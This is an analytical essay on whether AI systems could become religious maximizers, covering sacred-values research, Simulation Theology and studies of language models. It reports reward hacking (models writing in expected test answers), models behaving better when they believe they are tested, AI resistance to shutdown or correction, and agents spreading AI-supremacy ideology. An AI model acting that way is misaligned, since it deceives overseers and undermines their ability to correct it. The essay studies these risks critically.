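Whether an AI built to save souls would give up that goal depends largely on how its designers worded it. If they told it to save souls for as long as this is the right thing to do, it has a reason to listen when someone argues that forced baptism is wrong. It would still need a sound way of telling right from wrong, and designers who took that from their own theology might still get an AI that coerces people into the faith. Without such a clause, the AI could agree with the whole argument and force baptisms anyway.

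It would be especially hard to persuade an AI that enforces a scripture to give up its goal, because the goal refers to a text and to people's behaviour, which both exist whether or not God does. Suppose the AI became convinced that human beings had made up every word of the law. If its goal were to enforce whatever God has commanded, it would face a gamble like the soul-saver's. But if its goal were to reduce the number of people who work on the Sabbath, this belief would not affect that goal, and the AI would keep enforcing the Sabbath without believing in God.

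## Whether religious commitment is maximization, and whether it could make AI safer

Many believers would call an AI that enforces the Sabbath without believing in God, or one that counts baptisms, a parody of religion. Religions require many things that nobody could accumulate without limit. A commandment against lying forbids an act, and a duty to pray at dawn is complete once the person has prayed. A humble believer doesn't assume she knows how God wants the world to turn out. Many traditions also teach that faith has to be free, and if so, a forced conversion adds nobody to the faithful.

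Believers haven't always kept to this last teaching. The Quran contains a verse against compulsion in religion, and in 633 the Fourth Council of Toledo, a meeting of bishops in Visigothic Spain, ruled that nobody should convert Jews by force. But the bishops also ruled that Jews whom an earlier king had forced to be baptized must remain Christians.

Free assent also fits badly with the idea that God wants as many believers as possible, since an all-powerful God could make everyone believe. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, notes that on some theological views God can intervene anywhere but holds back to leave room for human free will. He compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it. Although they care a great deal about the outcome, they might decide against the serum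 out of respect for the child's autonomy and go on hoping.

A designer might try to capture this by telling an AI to count only conversions that people choose freely. The AI would then have a better target than the number of entries in a register, but it would still maximise that target.

### One value, three kinds of agent

Suppose a church wants people to convert freely, and grant that it can always tell which conversions are free. Its AI has three plans.

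| Plan | Free conversions | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Answer people who write in with questions | 20,000 | None |
| Open a mission in every city | 1 million | None |
| Sabotage other religions' broadcasts, then open the missions | 3 million | Other believers lose their stations |

A maximizer that preaches honestly and forces nobody to convert still chooses to sabotage competing broadcasts, because more people then hear its preaching.

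An agent under a constraint against sabotage rules out the third plan before comparing the others. If it prefers more conversions to fewer, it then opens the missions. Raising the third plan's total to three billion would not change this choice.

The remaining agent is a satisficer, which takes the first plan it finds that is good enough. If it needs 10,000 conversions and considers the easiest plan first, it answers letters. But it has no objection to sabotage, and would have chosen sabotage if it had considered that first. If the target were two million, only sabotage would reach it, so the satisficer would choose sabotage, while the constrained agent would miss the target.

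So satisficing protects people only while a harmless plan can reach the target. If the AI responds to uncertainty by maximizing its chance of reaching 10,000, it has become a maximizer again, like Bostrom's AI that never finishes checking its 32 paperclips. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do its work, because that would reach the target with little effort.

A constraint protects people more reliably, but only if the agent treats it as a limit on its own conduct. Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, describes Paul Hill, who believed that abortion was murder and killed a physician, John Britton, and Britton's bodyguard. If Hill had treated the ban on murder as a constraint, it would have forbidden him to shoot anyone. He instead made it his goal to stop others from breaking the ban, like an AI that enforces the Sabbath. In his last words before his execution, he urged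 people who shared his belief to "do what you have to do to stop it". The critics are right that religions are full of prohibitions, but a believer or an AI could turn many of them into goals in the same way.

### Sacred values in people

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000, quoted in Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet*) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or trading it for them. People can also hold things sacred without a God, and *Omission and Compromise* gives flags and national holidays as examples.

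Tetlock and his colleagues call trading a sacred value for an ordinary one a "taboo trade-off". In two of their five studies, people responded to proposals to put a price on sacred values with moral outrage and with "cleansing", or efforts to restore their own sense of being moral. But people often go along with such a trade once someone redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values, according to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003).

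Most of this research took place in laboratories, with North American students and unrealistic scenarios. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) examined whether people in a real conflict were as flexible. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed as moral absolutists those who rejected any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. This group made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

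Each participant reacted to a hypothetical peace deal. A randomly chosen third saw a basic deal, another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest saw the basic deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. These are the deals from one of the two experiments each group took part in.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
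| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

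The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. For them, the symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. It cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. The concession didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work, so that doesn't explain the change.

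A maximizer would not react like this. Extra money can't make a deal worse for an agent that cares only about results, because the agent could leave it unspent. Someone trying to maximize the number of Jewish homes or returning refugees could do a great deal with $100 billion. The absolutists seem to have cared about what it would mean to accept payment. Ginges and Atran describe such people as acting on "principles rather than prospects" when the two conflict.

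The evidence is limited because the deals were hypothetical and the researchers measured feelings and support for violence, not how people would respond to a real treaty. Outrage at a bribe can also be a good bargaining tactic, since a reputation for being impossible to buy may bring better offers, but this explains the response to money better than the response to symbolic concessions. Atran, writing for Library of Social Science (2016), reports that material offers also backfired in research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, which makes a local peculiarity less likely. A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, adds that people in such conflicts may still do a good deal of ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

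### Refusing to sell a shrine

Ginges and his colleagues reject the idea that a sacred value is an ordinary value with infinite weight, which would imply that every absolutist is a maximizer. They argue that people compare sacred values and trade one against another when they conflict.

Giving sacred things infinite weight misrepresents how people value them. If a developer offers to build two new shrines in exchange for demolishing an old one, an AI that maximises the number of shrines accepts. Giving each shrine an infinite weight relative to money doesn't help, because the AI still prefers two shrines to one and would demolish the old shrine even if the deal bankrupted its owners. Someone who holds the old shrine sacred would probably refuse, and might find the offer insulting. She also doesn't particularly want there to be as many shrines as possible.

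This supports the complaint that the religious maximizer is a poor portrait of religious people, but it doesn't make their kind of commitment safe to copy in an AI. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* reports that people are more willing to use violence to defend sacred values than ordinary ones, and that sacred values are hard for others to influence. An AI with an absolutist's psychology would have no reason to conquer the world to increase a total, but it might react violently to a proposed compromise. It would also be harder to negotiate with. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI can buy off the baptism maximizer with ten billion baptisms only because the maximizer is willing to make a deal for more baptisms.

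The experiments are also about people, and an AI would acquire human restraint about sacred things only if its designers knew how to build it in. It is much easier to specify a number for the AI to increase.

### Would an AI's religion have to be genuine?

Some scholars of religion doubt that an AI could be religious. In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, Dorobantu (2024) argues that stories such as Asimov's "Reason", in which the robot Cutie works out who must have made it and starts to worship, mistake religion for a theory about the world. Dorobantu favours an account in which human religion grew out of bodily experience. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar distinguishes an early "shamanic" phase of ritual and trance dancing from a much later "doctrinal" phase of gods and theology. Singing, dancing and eating together release endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, which make people feel good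 and bond them to one another. Shared stories later allowed people to trust strangers beyond the 150 or so individuals a human brain can keep track of. Doctrine was added to the ritual and never replaced it.

A robot has no endorphins, and it may have no trouble keeping track of more than 150 people. Dorobantu adds that even a conscious AI would probably have a very alien mind. It might think ten thousand times faster than we do, sense people through their wireless devices, and have complete access to its own workings. If religious longing comes partly from not understanding ourselves, such an AI would have little reason to feel it. He thinks religious robots are unlikely, but he doesn't think theology rules them out, because a loving God might want a relationship with any creature capable of one.

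Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, expects the opposite. He argues that if a robot ever equals us in intellect, free will and emotional response, it will need what people use to make sense of their lives, including religion. He thinks a robot's request to join our religious communities will be part of how we recognise it as our equal. Clocksin (2024), in *Religion and the Android*, suggests how this could happen. An android that lived among people would need to see others as persons, including people who were absent or imaginary. He thinks it is a small step from there to acknowledging dependence on a divine person.

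These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Geraci describes what a humanlike robot would do, while Dorobantu doubts that robots will be humanlike. Dorobantu has more evidence, at least if Dunbar is right about how religion began. But the history of religion in one species can't show that other minds couldn't become religious in a different way, and Clocksin's step from imaginary people to God is a conjecture that nobody has tested on a robot.

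The dispute hardly matters for the religious maximizer. The AI with the baptism register had no longing for God, no sense of mystery and perhaps no experiences at all. It needed only a number to increase and the skill to increase it. Dorobantu's criteria for authentic religion, such as sentience and vulnerability, are not part of the formula for expected utility. If he is right, an AI could end up with a religion's doctrine and nothing else. The AI with the register was pursuing something much like that, a doctrine without worshippers. Geraci himself fears that robots will share our values "all too well" and chase power and profit.

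### Borrowing from religion to make AI safer

Religion might also be useful for restraining an AI. In *Religion and Superintelligence*, Lincoln Cannon (2015; not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) thinks a religious superintelligence could be the best kind or the worst, "sublimely compassionate or horribly oppressive". He regards religion as the most powerful social technology for getting people to work hard towards a common goal, and as neither good nor evil in itself. This is an opinion from an interview, and he gives no way to predict which kind we would get. The more detailed proposals below try to specify which parts of religion to borrow, but none of them reports a test on an AI.

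A 2025 proposal is to copy the persistence of religious commitment without copying any creed. The reasoning is that law-abiding people may steal bread in a famine, while many devout people keep their principles in situations that no scripture foresaw. An AI trained first on stories that embody a set of values, and only later on abstract arguments about them, might hold on to those values in the same way. Its goal would be to stay faithful to them, so it would have less reason to look for loopholes.

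The riskiest part of the proposal is that the AI should resist criticism of its own foundations, as some religions teach their members to regard doubt as dangerous. A designer who instils the wrong values needs to be able to correct them, but an AI that treats correction as temptation would have been designed with the same goal-content integrity that makes a religious maximizer so hard to retrain. The proposal acknowledges that an AI that resists challenges also resists updating, that subtle errors could be harder to notice, and that reinterpreted values might lead to an AI crusade. One critic also doubts the premise, because people often lose their faith when they meet ideas that their religion didn't prepare them for, and believers often break their own rules. The proposal leaves implementation details for later.

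Bostrom's draft takes humility from religion instead of persistence. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whatever powers dominate at the largest scale, which could be advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. The host may have norms, and we would have both prudential and moral reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. Such an AI would be modest and cooperative. Bostrom also suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong, whatever the goal.

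He also suspects that the host would prefer AIs whose desire for resources is easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. A maximizer whose utility is proportional to the number of galaxies would be indifferent between the two, and would take the gamble if it offered 101 galaxies.

But somebody has to work out what the host wants, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do this better than we could. An AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this. An AI that was mistaken about what the host wanted for us could act just as obediently on its mistake, and people would have no higher authority to appeal to. Bostrom argues for humility towards the host, but says much less about how to stop an AI from claiming to speak for it.

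### Simulation Theology

The most developed proposal, Simulation Theology, deals directly with that problem. It is a worldview for AI systems, designed by Habdank (2026) in *A testable framework for AI alignment* and modeled on how engineers train robots. Engineers run many virtual robots in a simulated world, pool their experience to train one network, and then install that network in a physical machine. Simulation Theology supposes that our universe is a simulation of this sort, run from outside by a "Higher-Level Optimizer," and that humans are being trained in it, with each human life supplying experience to a shared network.

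Habdank then borrows from a kind of robot training in which the network can learn only from its own actions. An AI's actions come from a different source, so it can't take humanity's place. A coerced person's actions reflect the will of whoever is coercing her, which spoils the data. The network also learns very little from lives that are all alike. An AI that killed people, enslaved them or made their lives all alike would therefore make the simulation worthless, and the optimizer might end it, along with the AI.

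This gives the AI three reasons to behave well. It has a purpose because the world exists for humanity, a stake because its own existence depends on the simulation continuing, and an observer from whom it can hide nothing. Habdank doesn't claim that any of this is true. He chose the optimizer's purpose so that harming people would work against the AI's own interests, and he wants designers to tell the AI openly that the worldview is constructed.

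The theology takes the opposite view of conversion from a religious maximizer. The optimizer is training minds to work where nobody can supervise them, so it has no use for devotion that lasts only under pressure. An AI that held this worldview would describe it to anyone who asked but would not promote it. It would also accept legitimate decisions to shut it down, since turning off one AI doesn't end the simulation.

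Habdank answers the problem in Bostrom's draft with what he calls the authority limit. The optimizer knows everything about the present state of the simulation but not its future, because it is running the simulation to find out what the training will produce. No one inside can know what it intends beyond a general direction, so no one can claim its approval for an action. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the answer doesn't exist yet. But what ruins a training run is known in advance. The theology therefore has firm prohibitions but only vague goals, which leaves a maximizer very little to maximise.

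### Fear of a higher power

The observer is meant as a backstop, and there is some evidence that being watched affects behavior. Habdank cites stress tests in which Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. But believing in a test is very different from believing in an all-seeing creator, and he also cites agents that knowingly broke rules during evaluations in 2026.

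He expresses the deterrent as an inequality. Let p be the probability the AI gives to the theology, q the probability that a harmful plan would provoke the optimizer, L the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. The plan is irrational if

p × q × L > G.

With p and q both at 10% and L at 1,000, the threat deters any plan that gains less than 10. Habdank argues that the AI can't calculate q because it can't see how much harm the optimizer will tolerate, so it should err on the side of caution. An expected-utility maximizer would use its best guess of q.

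The threat is also much weaker against a maximizer than it looks. The baptism maximizer values the simulation only for the baptisms it makes possible, so it would give up a certain one million baptisms for any chance above 1% of getting a hundred million by a coup. If only the optimizer could stop the coup, p × q would have to reach 99% to deter the AI. The AI would have to be almost certain both that the theology was true and that the coup would provoke the optimizer.

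An AI with a more easily satisfied goal is much easier to deter. If a million baptisms gave it a utility of 0.9 and a hundred million gave it 0.95, about a 5.3% chance that the optimizer would end the simulation would be enough to deter it. In an earlier book, Bostrom suggested that an AI that thought it might be in a simulation could try to please the simulators, but Habdank recounts that he was describing an AI with modest goals. Fear of a higher power works best on an agent that already has most of what it wants, and such an agent is less dangerous to begin with.

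Creators other than the optimizer could also run simulations, for many different purposes. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who might be living in a simulation should try to be more entertaining and care less about others. An AI that knows its designers chose the kindly version for their own protection has little reason to think that version more likely than the rest. As with Pascal's wager, the result depends on how the AI divides its probability among creators it can't observe. Habdank accepts that the theology won't deter an AI that doesn't believe it, so he relies first on shared purpose.

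### Old problems in a new theology

Habdank lists nine ways the theology could fail, several of which have precedents in the history of religion. The AI might decide that suffering is valuable training and allow it or even cause it. It might appoint itself the optimizer's enforcer and judge which people serve the purpose of the world. Someone could pose as a prophet and give it false messages from the optimizer. It might also lose its faith or pretend to believe.

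The AI might also resist shutdown because it thought the simulation needed it, or rearrange people's lives to make them more varied. Training it on a theory about the purpose of the world might have side effects such as grandiosity. The training could also amount to lying to the AI, which is why Habdank insists on telling it that its worldview is a construction.

His reply to many of these is the authority limit. Under this rule, an AI that can't know what the optimizer wants has no grounds for causing suffering on its behalf, and a message supposedly from the optimizer can't authorise anything the AI wouldn't otherwise do. The rule is sensible, but it protects people only if the AI treats it as a constraint. An AI that maximised what it took to be the simulation's purpose could agree that its knowledge was imperfect and still act on its best estimate, as maximizers do under uncertainty.

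Nobody knows whether an AI would take the rule that way, because Habdank proposes experiments but reports none. Researchers would give copies of one model the same amount of training on different material, then compare them with a copy that gets none. Habdank thinks the theology's structure would need rethinking if any of the alternatives below did as well as the full theology.

| Training material | What a match with the full theology would suggest |
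|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Any extra safety training would do |
| An equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to safety | The effect comes from having a story |
| An all-seeing observer without consequences | Feeling watched is enough |
| A threat of shutdown or punishment | Deterrence is enough |
| The AI's survival depends on human welfare, with no simulation | A shared interest is enough |
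| A plain statement that human flourishing matters | The purpose is enough |
| The theology's rules without the theology | The rules are enough |

Researchers would mainly measure how much each model's behavior changes when it thinks nobody is watching, how often it acts covertly, and whether it accepts being shut down. They could run a first version right away by putting each text into an existing model's instructions, although the model might ignore the text or only play along with it.

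The last row is the most relevant to whether religion adds anything. Simulation Theology forbids coercion, deception and resistance to shutdown, and it tells the AI to protect the conditions for a good human life without trying to maximise them. All of these could be written as plain rules for an AI that had never been told about the optimizer. Habdank says the rules should be preferred if the model trained on them behaved just as well.

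## Whether AI systems built today could become religious maximizers

The baptism maximizer has a utility function, a formula somebody wrote for how good each state of the world is. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers train them on human writing and human judgements, and never enter such a formula. Sceptics conclude that the religious maximizer is a kind of machine that hardly anyone is making.

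### How a language model gets its goals

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in billions of human texts. When a prediction resembles the real continuation, an algorithm strengthens the connections that produced it, and otherwise it weakens them. The billions of numbers that the algorithm adjusts, called parameters, gradually encode patterns in how people write.

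Language models are pretrained on text by writers who include bishops, Buddhist monks and atheists, and they learn to continue all of it. A model given only the words "The purpose of life is" might assign a 5% probability to "to glorify God" as the continuation, but 90% if three pages of catechism came first. In both cases, pretraining rewards the model for predicting the text well, not for making the world more devout.

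The model is then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge its answers, and an algorithm makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer they approve of. Developers may also give the model a written "constitution" of ethical rules. The feedback covers requests on many subjects, so a model that turned every conversation towards baptism would be rated poorly. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model is active only while it processes an input. Heylighen says that such a system has "acquired preferences", unlike an organism, whose values come from having to keep itself alive.

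But reinforcement learning algorithms do push a single number, the reward, as high as they can. This doesn't mean that the model has reward as its goal. A diocese that promoted priests according to attendance would end up with priests who fill pews, some of whom might never think about the figures, and probably also a few who inflated them.

Language models do something similar. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which reports on tests run before the model's release, describes models that had to write a program that would pass certain tests and just wrote in the answers the tests expected. This is the same trick as forging the baptism register. Opus 4 did it 67% less on average than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and simple instructions could greatly reduce it. So misspecification also affects systems without a written utility function. Still, a model that cheats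 to get one task marked as finished is very different from one whose goal is to pass as many tests as possible forever.

### What if somebody wrote a single goal?

Some sceptics rejected the scenario long before today's language models existed. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, argues that an AI needn't be an agent. A machine that only answers questions has no aim beyond answering correctly, and even a machine that acts can do so without full autonomy. He also thinks the disaster depends on a long chain of unlikely events. If five such events each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

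That multiplication is reliable only if the events are independent and the disaster needs every one of them. If one event makes the next more likely, or there are several routes to disaster, the probability of disaster could be much higher. His remark that most AI programs aren't agents is also less true now. As Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind Viruses*, agents based on language models now hand tasks to one another and work in teams on shared code.

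Özkural then supposes that somebody does build an autonomous AI far more intelligent than people, which he calls a "computational deity", and gives it a goal that sounds good. He considers eleven such goals, four of which could go wrong as follows.

| Goal | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Preserve and spread life and culture | The AI decimates humanity to heal the Earth |
| Maximise the number of free minds | It fills the universe with identical small minds |
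| Maximise wisdom | It tortures people to measure how much pain they can tolerate |
| Maximise energy production | It turns the Earth into a nuclear furnace |

Özkural had hoped to rank the eleven goals from benevolent to malevolent but found no clear line between them. He concludes that "when zealously carried out, any such fundamental principle can be harmful to some." None of the goals is a religious doctrine, but an AI told to maximise free minds fails in the same way as one that baptises the smallest organism that counts as a person. Özkural therefore disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how likely anyone is to build such an agent, and much less about what it would do.

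Özkural's remedies include giving the AI several goals that balance one another, or a fixed budget of space, time and energy. Once that is used up, the AI waits for a new command. He also suggests a "prime directive" against interfering with other intelligent agents. A strict version might stop an AI from preaching to people as well as coercing them. He thinks an agent with no other rule would be "quite embarrassed in company", so he wants to add social instincts.

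### Keeping many things within limits

Heylighen develops the idea of balance much further. He takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. Where a maximizer looks for the highest utility, an agent of Ashby's sort accepts any action a for which

Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ(a) ≤ Hᵢ for every i,

where xᵢ(a) is the value of variable i after the action, and Lᵢ and Hᵢ are its lower and upper limits.

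Suppose a parish council wants at least 20 baptisms a year but no more than 200, because its clergy can't prepare more people. It also wants to spend less than £50,000 and receive no complaints about pressure. Evening classes that lead to 60 baptisms meet all these limits. Once a plan is within the limits, the council doesn't favour it for producing more baptisms. Offering food in return for baptism might produce 5,000 baptisms and 900 complaints, so the council rejects it, whereas a maximizer that counts baptisms prefers it.

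This protects only what is on the list, and Heylighen thinks nobody could write a complete one. He points out that organisms rely instead on many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times and hold one another in check. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous, and fear can suddenly overrule hunger. He thinks that language models have a rudimentary version of this, because they learn from texts by people with conflicting values. If someone asked a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it would look for machinery and materials but would not suggest human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

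Religion is a harder case than paperclips because people have written a great deal about crusades, forced baptisms and the punishment of apostates, and some of those writers approved. Heylighen assumes that published texts mostly condemn unethical acts. That may be true of modern texts, but if a model is playing the part of an inquisitor, coercion could easily be a plausible continuation.

He also argues that a strict maximizer couldn't work in the real world because it would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and endless other things. Heylighen concludes that intelligence needs values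 to pick out what is relevant, and that the usual argument for instrumental convergence therefore fails.

This is a good argument that no agent could find the best plan, but a plan can be dangerous without being the best. Chess programs beat the strongest human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. The baptism maximizer could be dangerous if it noticed its off switch, even if it ignored termites and sunspots. A designer could also combine the two approaches, using a language model to suggest relevant plans and a simple count of baptisms to choose among them.

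Heylighen makes one important exception to his optimism, for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Selection would favour the agents that made the most copies, whether or not they were useful to people, so he advises against giving agents this ability.

### Talk, preference and pursuit

Any model trained on human writing can produce religious talk, such as a hymn. A model with a stable religious preference would keep favouring religious outcomes when people changed the wording, the subject or the role they gave it, and would give up something else to get those outcomes. A religious maximizer would also act on that preference without ever treating any amount as enough. Researchers have recorded plenty of religious talk, but the evidence for a stable religious preference is weak, and none of the studies described here found a model pursuing a religious goal without limit.

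### Claude's "spiritual bliss"

Before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected pairs of copies of the model and let them talk, with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most were writing about themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji (2,725 spirals in one conversation) or blank space that stood for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of the conversations.

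Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations drift into from many starting points. The company says it didn't intentionally train the model to do this and that other Claude models do it too. Claude also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one test, Claude began by planning a criminal network with hidden drop points and ended with Zen-like phrases about a gateless gate.

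Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the two copies as entering "some sort of feedback loop". Heylighen thinks that feedback from users makes models sycophantic. If so, the loop might start because each copy agrees with the other a little more warmly at every turn. This is a guess, but it would explain why the bliss takes so long to appear.

The copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings, although they often drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. They also didn't seem to seek the state out. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual language appeared. An agent that wanted as much bliss as possible would have had a reason to continue. However, when Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude said that such conversations should continue. That is some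 evidence of a preference, but Anthropic warns that it trained Claude to be helpful, not to report accurately on its internal states.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic offered Claude pairs of tasks and told it to do whichever it preferred. Claude showed no consistent preference for any topic. It rated 87.2% of the harmful tasks below doing nothing. One of its lowest-rated tasks was to devise a strategy for infiltrating schools and indoctrinating students with extremist ideologies, which is roughly what a ruthless missionary would want to do. Anthropic was testing its own model and wasn't looking for religious goals, but the results show no sign of one.

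### The Church of Molt

In late January 2026, a Reddit-style forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents only. Within days, agents were posting prophecies, hymns and sermons for the "Church of Molt" and its religion, Crustafarianism. Fortune (2026) reported that the religion had five tenets and a guiding text, "The Book of Molt". According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), it treats consciousness as a kind of molting and teaches that an agent's memory survives in backups of SOUL.md, the file that describes its personality. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found testimonials, doctrinal disputes and groups of posts with phrases such as "eternal prompt, amen".

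People had a large part in this. They can give their agents a type of personality (Michigan Public, 2026), and they register the agents and direct them to post about certain subjects (WBUR, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that their instructions probably ranged from "post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word. But comments appeared too quickly for people to have written them all.

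Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents on Moltbook typically wake up on a schedule, every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the timing irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average:

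CoV = σ / μ

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 and 4 hours has the same average gap but a CoV well above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between.

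The account that first announced the Church of Molt posted at irregular intervals. Its opening post offered 63 "Prophet seats", which Li thinks sounds like a human joke. A security breach also created a natural experiment by taking Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site returned on 3 February, owners had to log their agents in again, and Crustafarianism's share of posts fell from 0.51% before the breach to 0.18% afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that the religion depended on human effort.

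This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Li had no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted with which to test the method, and an agent's timing could be irregular for other reasons. The fall in posts could also mean that people had tired of the joke. Li describes the restart inconsistently, saying in one place that human-prompted agents came back first and in another that scheduled agents did.

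*Agents in the Wild* takes the opposite view, that religion on Moltbook "emerges organically", while *Let There Be Claws* leaves open whether it came from prompts, the agents' interaction or both. Probably a person started Crustafarianism and agents then elaborated on it, since language models are good at elaborating on a theme.

Even if the agents had invented Crustafarianism entirely by themselves, they won few converts. *Agents in the Wild* reports 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the Crustafarian community on a site with 27,269 agents, or fewer than one subscriber per 500 agents. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time. An agent that wanted converts would presumably have followed up with anyone who showed interest.

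### Coherent preferences

Moltbook and the bliss conversations show what models write when people give them a lot of freedom. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested preferences more directly by asking models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world. If a model prefers a new hospital to a new church, the church to a school, and the school to the hospital, its preferences are circular and no utility function can describe them. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, were more decisive, and answered more consistently when the researchers varied the same comparison.

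The method allows for some inconsistency. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, it uses a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a fixed number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of each outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If the hospital has an average utility of 1, the church has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the hospital about 84% of the time. In *Utility Engineering*, such predictions became more accurate as models grew larger.

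This trend counts against sceptics such as Heylighen, who claims that no single utility function can capture the many values in a language model, and that its answers to different prompts may imply inconsistent ones. But some evidence supports him. Eleos AI Research interviewed Claude Opus 4 as part of Anthropic's tests and found that simple changes in the prompt could make it insist that it was a person or dismiss itself as a pattern-matching system. Both findings could be right, because a model might rank hospitals and churches consistently in a series of forced choices and still describe itself differently when somebody rephrases the question. *How AI Systems Think About Education* notes that people still debate whether AI systems have values at all, and that many assume the systems' answers only reflect biases in the training data.

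Having coherent preferences also doesn't make a model a maximizer. A priest might have perfectly consistent preferences about hospitals, churches and schools and still take holidays. And when a model chooses an outcome in a questionnaire, that doesn't show it would act to bring it about. To find a religious maximizer this way, researchers would have to show that a model valued each additional saved soul however many were already saved, that souls outweighed everything else and that this preference guided its actions. The general finding about coherence doesn't establish any of these.

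### Changing an agent's mind

A maximizer tries to protect its goal from change. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how easily one AI agent could talk others into a new goal. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent had different standing instructions, which gave it an ideology to spread. At first, it could only send messages. Another language model had rewritten these instructions over several generations, using scores for how well each version spread. This resembles the selection for copying that worries Heylighen, except that the ideas were copied rather than the agents.

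Near the end, the researchers warned the agents that they were about to lose everything in their working memory, and let them write notes in a permanent file. A language model scored the notes from 0 to 3 for how strongly they advocated the ideology. Only agents with a score of 3 counted as converts.

The ideologies were whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI. Whale welfare and AI welfare generally spread more easily than the two harmful ones. Agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI supremacy, but those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. In one run, the agents started a project to preserve whale sounds. In another, about German supremacy, an agent wrote in its notes that the project's files "have been purged and aligned with the Mandate".

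None of these ideologies was a religion, but the agents that adopted them acted somewhat like missionaries, passing on the message and writing it down for later. Their goals also seem too easy to change for these agents to be maximizers. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, while idle agents with no task or identity were more susceptible. The ideology also spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

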